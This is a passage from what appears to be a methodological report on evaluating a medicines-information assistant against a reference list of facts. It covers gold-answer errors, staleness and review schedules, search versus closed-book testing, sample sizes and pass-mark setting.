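A gold answer may be wrong even after a pharmacist has confirmed the interaction and added it to the list, either because someone misread a table at the start or because the official advice has since changed. Either error makes a correct assistant look wrong. If the answer was never right, the agency has to regrade every assistant it has tested on that fact, but if the answer became outdated in March, the results from February are still valid.

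*WiDiff* (2026), a tool for analysing Wikidata's edit history, notes that editors change values because the world has changed, because the old value was wrong, or because they disagree with one another, and that some edits are vandalism. The reason is not clear from the changed value alone, so the agency should record a reason and a date whenever it changes a gold answer.

### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

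Wei and colleagues checked the answers in SimpleQA more carefully than most benchmark makers do. One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered the question independently. They kept the question only if the answers matched and the two people's sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 questions chosen at random, and 56 of those answers seemed to disagree with the gold answers. The automatic grader had misjudged 15 of the 56, and the third person had made mistakes on another 13. The remaining 28 came from real faults in the set, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't say whether a distance between cities was by road or by air. In other cases reputable sources disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

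The true rate could be higher. A third person who finds the same mistaken web page as the first two will agree with them, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The table shows how many questions were left after each step and how Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed. The score is an F1 that combines the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

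| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
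| Remove questions that all leading models get right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of these steps have little to do with wrong answers. The source-page rule stops one question writer's interests from dominating, and the search for duplicates caught groups such as 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions were removed because their sources conflicted.

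Still, 145 is 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached that step, four times the error rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. Haas and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard, but the gap probably also reflects their earlier preference, when choosing between questions, for ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. A question with a wrong gold answer looks hard because the grader marks correct answers to it as wrong, so selecting hard questions will also bring in faulty ones.

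The grading instructions also needed fixing. They originally required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so a model that gave 8,333 UN Volunteers in 2019 was marked wrong when the gold answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues now accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. They generally require an exact match for counts up to 50, allow about 1% either way up to 10,000, and allow about 5% above that. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points. The agency could not copy these margins, since a dose 5% above the maximum is an overdose. It should require the exact value but accept different units, so that 4 grams and 4,000 milligrams both count.

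To find other weak points, Haas and colleagues had the grader, a language model, mark the same responses ten times. They then read the responses whose marks varied most. Under the new instructions, the grader must judge only the part of a response that answers the question. It must also mark a response as not attempted if the response lists several candidates without choosing one, so a model can't score by listing guesses.

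Average scores across the 13 models tested were almost the same on the two versions, because cleaning made the set easier and the last step made it harder again. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new version, but this is weak evidence about its knowledge, since its own wrong answers had helped to decide which questions stayed.

### Errors in other question sets

Many sets are less accurate than SimpleQA. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for the exam benchmark MMLU, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports mistakes in fifteen benchmarks, some of them in very easy questions. In one question, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The gold answer for how many he brought is nine, but the correct answer is six.

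Answers to difficult questions are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions meant to challenge the strongest models. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were incorrect or misleading, and the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 641 questions as released, repaired 1,170 and could not settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the wording or the worked solution, so not all of the repaired questions had wrong answers. Seven models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was faulty.

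The quality of Wikidata's facts varies by type. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared Wikidata's answers about obscure subjects with Wikipedia and primary sources. Its percentages are rough because the project made only about 120 such checks by hand.

| Fact | Answers that passed | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None reported |
| Founding year | about 95% | Li's software extracted the wrong date |
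| Founder of an organisation | 75% | Wikidata names another organisation |
| Sculptor | about 70% | Wikidata names the bronze foundry |
| Screenwriter | 50% | Wikidata names the author of the story |
| Company headquarters | 25% | The company has moved |

The most common fault was that a question had more than one correct answer. Wikidata may list the painter of a certain "Madonna and Child", but dozens of works have that title. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) also found that the share of usable questions varied widely by source. Its auditors accepted 83.6% of the questions from NQ-Open, which come from real searches, but only 42.6% of those from PopQA, which come from Wikidata triples.

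*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a set of medical calculations whose original answers relied partly on GPT-4. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the code counted one component of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. The study recommends keeping these questions and changing the gold answer to "not applicable". The agency could include similar questions to identify assistants that calculate a dose even when the calculation does not apply to the patient.

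*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in well-known sets reappear in later ones built from them, sometimes in many variants, because nobody rechecks an answer that seems settled. The agency's sources can share errors in the same way, so if two of them agree on a dose, the agency should check whether one copied it from the other.

### Why a 3% error rate defeats a 99% target

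Suppose that 60 of the agency's 2,000 gold answers, or 3%, are wrong. An assistant that knows every fact will disagree with all 60 and score 97%. To score 99%, an assistant has to repeat at least 40 of the errors. A 99% target would therefore reject the perfect assistant and accept only assistants that are wrong about at least 40 facts. With e for the share of gold answers that are wrong:

score of an assistant that is always right = 1 − e

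An assistant may well repeat the errors, since models learn from many of the same pages that compilers consult. A score of 97% could therefore come from an assistant that is right about every fact or from one that is right about only 94% of them and repeats all 60 errors.

The perfect assistant would still meet the agency's illustrative requirement of 95% right, but it would fail the limit of 1% wrong because the evaluator would count 60 errors against it, three times the 20 allowed. The error rate in the gold answers therefore has to be well below the strictest figure in the requirement. For this list, a reasonable aim is no more than two wrong answers in 2,000.

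### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the list's error rate, the agency can draw facts at random from the whole list and have a pharmacist answer each from the official product information without seeing the gold answer. A second pharmacist settles any disagreement between the first pharmacist's answer and the gold answer. The agency can calculate the margin of error with the same formula it uses for a model's accuracy, replacing the accuracy with the share of wrong gold answers.

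*CHIRP* (2025) used this formula on GQA, a large set of questions about images. Nine of 100 sampled gold answers were wrong, which gives an interval of 3.4% to 14.6%. If the agency checked 400 facts and found 12 errors, its estimate would be 3%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7% (1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.017). The full list would then contain an estimated 27 to 93 wrong answers, and correcting the 12 already found would not fix the rest.

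The formula doesn't work when an audit finds no errors, because it returns a margin of zero. The exact upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Experts who audited 209 generated mathematics questions for *VeRA* (2026) found no errors, so the error rate is probably below 1.4%. But many of the questions were variants of one another and could share a mistake. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%. The agency's facts can also share a mistake, for example if a compiler copied ten of them from one outdated leaflet.

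To be 95% confident that no more than two of the 2,000 facts are wrong, the agency would have to check a sample of about 1,260 and find no errors. It might as well check all of them, which would take about 170 hours at five minutes a fact. Sampling makes more sense for lists too long to check in full, or as a test of whether the full check worked.

A quicker way to find errors is to check the questions where models disagree with the gold answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the gold answer was different. The gold answer was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged cases it checked. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) found a higher error rate in a sample of cases where a model and the gold answer linked a name to different entries in a knowledge base. Two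 judging models found the gold link incorrect in about 65% of these cases, though no human confirmed their verdicts.

These percentages apply only to the flagged questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrected a test of document reading in a similar way, states that its overall error rate will remain unmeasured until someone audits a random sample. *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of long-term memory in conversational agents, shows how misleading a selective sample can be. Its first audit took 70 of 100 questions from those that an automatic check had rejected, and annotators judged 69% of the gold answers correct. Most rejected questions never reached the released set, for which the estimate is 97.8%. The agency should look for errors where there is disagreement, but use random samples to estimate how common they are.

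### Rates of change and review dates

Gold answers that pass every audit still go out of date. If 5% of the agency's 2,000 facts change each year, 100 go stale in the first year and 5% of the other 1,900, or 95, in the second:

stale after two years = 2,000 × (1 − 0.95²) = 195

This assumes that every fact is equally likely to change. If the changes all fall within a group of 200 facts, half of which change each year, only 150 are stale after two years, but they make up three quarters of that group. Reviewing the whole list once a year would waste time on the stable facts and check the changeable ones too rarely.

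The agency should therefore sort its facts by how fast they change. If a share r of a group changes each year and the agency tolerates a stale share s, the longest interval between reviews, in years, is:

t = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − r)

The rates in the table are invented, and s is 1%.

| Fact | Changes in a year | Review at least every |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient of a product | 0.1% | 10 years |
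| Maximum daily dose | 5% | 10 weeks |
| Whether a medicine is in short supply | 50% | 5 days |

The middle row also shows how strict the agency's 1% limit on wrong answers is. If the whole list changed at 5% a year and nobody updated it, a perfectly informed assistant would exceed the limit in about ten weeks.

Updating the list at fixed intervals is a fallback. A medicines regulator approves most of these changes itself, so it could update the list on the day it approves a new dose. Nobody tells the compilers of general lists when, for example, a company moves its head office.

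Each entry should hold the answer, the date from which it applies, its source, and the dates of the last and next checks. It should also keep earlier answers with their own dates. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) uses such dates in Wikidata to find facts that changed after a model's training data ended, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

A question that includes a date, such as "What was the maximum dose on 1 January 2025?", has a permanent answer, but a patient needs the current maximum. Wei and colleagues banned questions that merely added "as of 2023", arguing that these would make the set contrived. Having the model date its own answer is more useful, although this is difficult for models. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia fell by an average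 of 21.7% when the models also had to get the date right.

If a fact's review date passes and nobody has confirmed the answer, the fact should expire, meaning evaluators stop scoring it until someone checks it. They should still report it as untested. Otherwise the agency could help an assistant pass by neglecting facts the assistant gets wrong, and scores would change for reasons unrelated to the model, as they did when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026.

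### How stale existing answers are

Lists that take their answers from Wikidata inherit its delays. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes a system at Apple that updates a large knowledge base from Wikipedia and other sites. The paper reports that facts appeared on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they reached Wikidata, and that populations, net worths and unmarried partners were often stale. The average presumably leaves out updates that had not yet reached Wikidata, which can be years overdue. When Li checked, Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, California, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019.

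Apple's quality team audits about 2,000 random facts from the system each week and requires at least 95% of them to be correct. That may be good enough for a general knowledge base, but a reference set of 2,000 facts could meet that standard with 100 wrong answers.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured staleness in five popular question sets. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and software searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column multiplies the two before it.

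| Question set | Released | Answers that can change | Of these, outdated | Outdated share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The web search was wrong in about a tenth of the cases that people checked, so some "outdated" answers may still be correct. The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is probably much too high. In the study's other results, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's changeable questions, including 17% where that answer contradicted the gold answer. It therefore matched both answers on about 61%, so at most 39% could be outdated. Even so, between a quarter and a third or more of the changeable answers in these sets seem to be outdated.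 A set's age is a poor guide to how many of its answers are outdated, since TruthfulQA had the same outdated share as TriviaQA, which is five years older.

### When the list and the model have different dates

When a gold answer is stale, the evaluator marks a current model wrong and an outdated one right. Suppose the agency writes its list in 2026 and doesn't update it for two years, by which time 195 answers are stale. An assistant that answers every question correctly as of 2028 matches 1,805 gold answers, scores 90.25% and fails. Another assistant, whose answers all come from documents published in 2026, scores 100% and passes, although 195 of its answers are out of date. Some of those could be doses that the regulator has since lowered for safety.

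Jiang and colleagues found the same effect in practice. SelfAware's gold answer for the most populous country was still China, so a model that correctly said India lost the point. GPT-4o-mini lost points for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the set, compared with 9% to 15% for Llama 2, an older and smaller model. All eight models in the study date from 2023 or 2024. Models trained since then probably know more of the current answers, so an unrevised set would penalise them more.

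An assistant can still give outdated answers if the documents it reads are old, such as last year's leaflet. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than with BoolQ's gold answers. When given the passages, it agreed with the gold answers 12.2 points more often than with the current ones, probably because the passages were as outdated as the gold answers.

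An evaluator who has kept the earlier gold answers can tell these cases apart. An answer that matches the current gold answer is right, and one that matches an earlier gold answer is out of date. If an answer matches neither, either the assistant is wrong or the list has missed a change. When several assistants give the same unexpected answer, the evaluator has good reason to check the list.

### Admitting only timeless facts

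The simplest way to avoid all this is to leave out any fact that can change. Wei and colleagues did so for SimpleQA, for example by asking about a character's partner in a particular season of a television series instead of the partner in general. Such a set takes little work to maintain, and it makes sense for comparing models because the same questions can test one from 2024 and one from 2026.

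Excluding facts that change is a bad rule for choosing must-know facts. The agency's list would keep a tablet's active ingredient but lose new safety warnings, withdrawn products and maximum doses. A general-purpose list would lose every current head of government. People often ask about such facts because the answers change and what they remember may be out of date.

The rule also inflates the assistant's score. Suppose 1,700 of the 2,000 facts are stable and 300 can change, and the assistant gets 97% of the stable ones right but only 75% of the others. It scores 93.7% on the full list and fails. On the stable facts alone it scores 97% and passes, though it gives a wrong answer or none on 75 other facts that the agency has called must-know.

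It would be better to keep both kinds of facts, report them separately, and review the changing ones often. The two kinds also need different tests. A model cannot know from training about a warning issued after its training ended, so it cannot be expected to pass a closed-book test of recent changes. The agency should test those facts with the assistant connected to the current product information, as patients would use it. If the connection fails, the assistant should decline to give a dose and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

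## Testing a model on the set and fixing a pass mark

Once the gold answers are up to date, the agency can ask the assistant its questions. One right answer is weak evidence that the assistant can reliably give a fact, because the answer may have been right by chance, or the assistant may fail if another patient words the question differently.

### Stored facts and facts a model can reach

WikiProfile, a benchmark from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, tests each fact in several ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but cannot produce when asked (lost keys). In one of the paper's examples, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

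They started with the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that do not change and are hard to guess, then wrote questions about them. It also answered the questions with the help of Google Search, and if any question about a fact turned out to have several answers, the fact was out. After a manual check, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions each:

- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. The model sees the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
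- Four questions test whether the model can reach the fact without that text. Two follow the order of the original sentence and two reverse it. Each pair has one question in wording close to Wikipedia's and one in everyday wording.
- Four questions repeat the previous four in multiple-choice form.

Calderon and colleagues put each question to 13 models eight times and used a language model to grade the answers. They tested recall both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The grade for a question q is:

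g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as stored if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

| Model | Stored | Known without extended reasoning | Known with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
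| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of the facts even though it had stored them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts in the models trained to use it. The questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has already stored. As evidence, they note that reasoning recovered at most a fifth of the facts that a model had not stored.

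Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read pages. Without extended reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages. Reversed questions were also harder, except in the multiple-choice version, where the models could recognise an answer they had failed to produce. The agency should therefore avoid multiple choice, because patients who ask about a dose do not give the model a list of answers to choose from.

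The definitions exaggerate the contrast between storing and knowing, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to count as storing a fact but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, whatever its type, independently of the others. It would appear to have stored 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but to know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are close to those of leading models, even though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, and the results for rare facts suggest that the difficulty is real, but its measured size depends heavily on how many questions a model has to pass. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the original order, compared with about 65% when it also had to pass the reversed questions.

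The agency needs reversed questions for only some facts. Patients ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller, but hardly anyone asks which painkiller has a maximum dose of 4 grams. Drug interactions do need reversed questions. A patient who takes either a blood thinner or an antifungal may ask about the other, so the assistant should have to answer correctly in both cases.

The agency would also need stricter grading. Under the WikiProfile rule, a model can give the wrong answer three times out of eight and still pass. It also ignores refusals, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect grade. The rule is reasonable in a study of memory, but a patient needs the right dose every time, or at least a clear refusal.

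### How much the wording matters

An older model's score could depend heavily on how a researcher phrased the question. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote roughly 100 sentence patterns for each of 41 relations and asked models to fill in the missing word. Llama3-8B was right 34% of the time on average. Its score rose to 71% with the best pattern for each relation, and to 88% when a fact counted as correct if any pattern produced the right answer.

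The 88% is generous, because a model with hundreds of attempts at a question will sometimes guess correctly. The 34% is probably too low, because the model often misunderstood the task. Although the instructions asked for one word, it gave a one-word answer only 16% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues showed it four completed examples in the same pattern beforehand, its average rose to 73%, and the best-pattern score was 77%.

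Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Calderon and colleagues compared the wording close to Wikipedia's with the everyday wording in 104 tests, and none showed a significant difference. However, they compared overall success rates, so a model that missed different facts under each wording could still get the same total. Both wordings were also clear and complete, whereas patients misspell names, use brand names from other countries, and ask about three medicines in one sentence. The agency could take its wordings from helpline records, which would include such questions.

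A model can also lose marks for the form of its answer. One model got no credit for answering that the Washington Square Arch is made of marble, because the gold answer was "Tuckahoe marble". In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) made models choose their answers from a list of standard names. On questions that may have several correct answers, the F1 score of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. They conclude that strict marking had hidden much of the model's knowledge. Strict marking explains part of the rise, but a list that contains "Tuckahoe marble" also gives the model a hint, much as a multiple-choice question does. Accepting several forms of the right answer makes the marking less strict without giving a hint.

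### With or without search

A closed-book test measures the model alone, while a test with search measures a product made up of the model, the search tool and the documents the tool can find. If the agency's assistant will look things up for patients, a closed-book score may be a poor predictor of how accurate its answers will be.

The search part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps. One asks how many solo studio albums an unnamed singer had released before having the most followed Instagram account in 2017. The designers removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and gave all models the same search engine, Brave. The table shows the results next to the closed-book scores from FACTS Parametric.

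| Model | Closed-book: right | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |

These models date from 2025. By March 2026 the top scores had risen a little, to 85.6% with search and 78.9% without it, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

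Models' scores from memory were a poor guide to their scores with search. GPT-5 mini was 47 percentage points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book test but four points ahead on the search test, where it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure how much search helped it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on the same French trivia questions with and without search. Qwen3.5-9B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B without search, but search raised its accuracy from 47% to 79% and Llama's only from 51% to 63%.

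A shared search engine makes a ranking of models fair, but the agency's assistant will use its own search engine. The better test for a buyer is to put the questions to the finished product, as the AI company Oumi did with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions as searches, and that 91% of the summaries were correct after Google moved to Gemini 3, up from 85%. Google said the study had "serious holes". Even a perfect product would probably score about 97%, because some of SimpleQA's gold answers are wrong. The Decoder also reports a more worrying result: the linked pages did not confirm 56% of the correct answers. Only about 40% of the searches therefore gave a correct answer that a reader could verify from the links.

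Products can also search the web without opening the pages they find. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training ended, including 62 changes to US drug labels. With its own web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 93.5% of the open questions that it answered. But in over half of the cases where it searched, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In a further test, seven model configurations chose from identical search results. Of the answers given when the model had opened no page, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it had opened and cited one.

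Giving a model the right page reduced these errors. Gemma-4-31b endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when Walters and colleagues supplied it. The agency has the official leaflet for every authorised medicine, so its software could give the model the leaflet whenever a patient names a product.

A failed search may be worse than no search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult questions, with every document that supported the answer removed from the search results. Without search, and with four attempts at each question, the models found the right answer to 26.1% of the questions on average. With this search, they found the right answer to only 6.2%, because the results drew them away from answers they could have given from memory. The agency should run part of its test with the leaflets missing,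 to see whether the assistant declines to answer or gives a dose from the wrong document.

### Whether must-know facts have to be in memory

One argument for having a model memorize facts is that search works less well for complex questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a company test in which a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it. But when an answer combines many facts, each search takes time and brings in irrelevant text. Adding documents that did not contain the answer cut the model's scores by 30–40%, and special training reduced the loss to about 10%. A model also needs some knowledge of a subject to write a good search query. For these reasons, Yandex tests stable facts without search, although its product has a search tool, and relies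 on search for facts that change quickly.

On the other side, *Search From the Start* (2026) argues that models forget facts, confuse them with one another and retain outdated ones. It proposes teaching a model to look facts up from the start of training, instead of adding search at the end. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and trains small models on anonymised text so that they hold as few facts as possible. One of them answered 3.8% of LAMA's questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for an ordinary model of the same size. Given a text containing the answer, models trained this way matched their confidence to their accuracy better than ordinary ones. A medicines regulator might well prefer such a model because it would remember fewer old doses that could conflict with the current leaflet.

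Search is hardest to rely on when nobody has asked about the danger. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks the assistant to recommend something for a fungal infection. An assistant that does not know blood thinners and antifungals can interact has no reason to search for an interaction, and the patient has no reason to mention one. Models also differ in how readily they search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the questions that went beyond their memory, but a Mistral model searched on only 20%. When the Mistral model did not search, it declined to answer 59% of the time and gave a wrong answer 13% of the time.

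However, the agency does not have to leave that decision to the model. Ordinary software could check every medicine a patient mentions against the list of interactions and pass any warning to the assistant. The assistant would then have to recognise the names of medicines but not remember which ones are dangerous together. So whether the model has to remember a must-know fact depends on how the product works. If the model chooses when to search, the agency should turn search off and test the model on all the facts that would prompt it to search. If the software always supplies the leaflet and the warnings, the closed-book score matters much less.

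### How many questions, and how many times

Testing a sample can show that errors are rare, but only if the sample is large enough. If an assistant's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n random questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% at 299 questions:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If an assistant answers 299 randomly chosen questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. With one mistake, the same conclusion requires 473 questions, and with two it requires 628. Requiring a perfect score on 299 questions would also fail many good assistants. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

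The conclusion holds only for the population the sample came from. If the 299 questions all concern common medicines, they provide no evidence about rare ones. Sampling from real questions can also let a dangerous assistant pass if few of the questions concern the medicines it gets wrong. In the invented helpline data, only 230 of the 24,230 questions concerned the arthritis medicine or the blood thinner. An assistant that always got those wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 0.95%. It would meet a 1% limit while giving dangerous advice to every patient who asked about either medicine.

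Under requirement use, the agency can avoid this by testing all 2,000 facts, but the assistant may answer differently if tested again. Suppose it gets 1,900 facts right every time and each of the other 100 right half the time. A single run would show about 1,950 correct answers, or 97.5%, although the assistant can reliably state only 95% of the list. A second run would give a similar total, which could hide the fact that many of the wrong answers were about different facts.

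The agency can find the facts that the assistant answers unreliably only by repeating each question. If the assistant gets a fact wrong one time in ten, it still has a 43% chance of answering correctly eight times in a row (0.9⁸). It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The whole list would then require 58,000 answers, which is affordable. A full WikiProfile test collects more than 170,000 answers, and Calderon and colleagues put its cost at about $500 for a leading model.

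Repeating one wording 29 times would reveal little about other wordings, so it would be better to ask in 29 different ways. Nobody can list every way a patient might ask, so the agency is still sampling, but from wordings instead of facts. A result from polite, complete questions in the main official language would not cover a worried parent typing fragments in the other official language.

### What licensing examinations can offer

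Many examiners who license doctors and pharmacists set the pass mark using the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of practitioners first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves a licence. For each question, every panel member estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The average of all the estimates is the pass mark. Panels often revise their first estimates after discussing them and looking at how real candidates did.

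Suppose three pharmacists rate four facts from the invented list.

| Fact | First pharmacist | Second pharmacist | Third pharmacist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of a common painkiller | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| That patients take an arthritis medicine weekly, not daily | 95% | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| Whether a blood thinner is safe with an antifungal | 80% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
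| Whether a cough syrup contains sugar | 50% | 65% | 56% | 57% |

The pass mark for a test of these four facts would be (99 + 94 + 78 + 57) / 4 = 82%.

This method is better than choosing a round number, because the panel has to look at every question and anyone can see where the mark came from. But it was designed for people and relies on the panel's experience of them. Pharmacists have met many new colleagues and can picture one who barely qualifies, but they have no comparable experience of language models. The total is also a fair summary of what a pharmacist knows, because one who knows whether the cough syrup contains sugar almost certainly knows the painkiller's maximum dose. A model may know about the sugar but not the dose, so a good total can hide a mistake that no pharmacist would make.

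An estimate of 78% for the blood thinner also means something different for a model. For pharmacists, it means that about one borderline candidate in five would get the fact wrong, and most patients would never meet one of them. If the assistant has the fact wrong, every patient who asks may get the same bad advice. Examiners also accept gaps because a new pharmacist works beside more experienced ones and can check a reference book. An assistant that answers patients directly may have nobody to correct it.

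The agency could keep the panel but change its question. Instead of estimating what a borderline pharmacist would know, the members could decide how many injuries they would tolerate, then calculate the error rate that each fact allows:

highest tolerable error rate = tolerated injuries a year / injuries a year if the answer is always wrong

The table uses the invented injury figures from the helpline example and assumes the panel would tolerate one serious injury every ten years for each fact, or 0.1 a year. The last column shows how many consecutive correct answers the assistant would need to demonstrate the required error rate with 95% confidence.

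| Fact | Injuries a year if always wrong | Highest tolerable error rate | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of the painkiller | 30 | 0.33% | 898 |
| Weekly arthritis medicine | 18 | 0.56% | 538 |
| Blood thinner with antifungal | 8 | 1.25% | 239 |
| Whether a hay-fever tablet causes drowsiness | 0.9 | 11% | 26 |

The model now has to get the blood-thinner fact right at least 98.75% of the time, instead of 78%. The painkiller fact has the strictest limit because many people ask about it. Testing one fact 898 times is excessive for most facts on the list but feasible for a few hundred of the most dangerous ones.

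These limits apply to wrong answers, not refusals. They could replace the agency's overall limit of 1% wrong, under which a mistake about sugar in cough syrup counts the same as one about a blood thinner. The other half of the requirement, that the assistant answer at least 95% of the list correctly, mainly concerns usefulness. A sensible way to set that figure is to give helpline staff the same questions. If they answer 93% correctly and pass the rest to a specialist, patients would lose little from an assistant that did the same. If a panel demanded 99%, which the existing service has never achieved, patients might have to keep waiting on the telephone.

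### When developers have seen the list

If the agency publishes its list, developers will probably train on it, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain copies. This leakage helps requirement use but defeats sampling use, and it can be hard to detect. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gave two models 3,869 benchmark questions without any documents. A DeepSeek model got 36.7% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%. The paper takes DeepSeek's score as a sign that its training data overlapped substantially with the benchmarks, but the score could equally mean that DeepSeek's model knew more. *LiveBrowseComp* notes of its own results that a model with broad enough general knowledge can answer questions it has never seen. A better check is to test the model on new questions about equally well-known facts, since a sharp drop in accuracy would be hard to explain without leakage.

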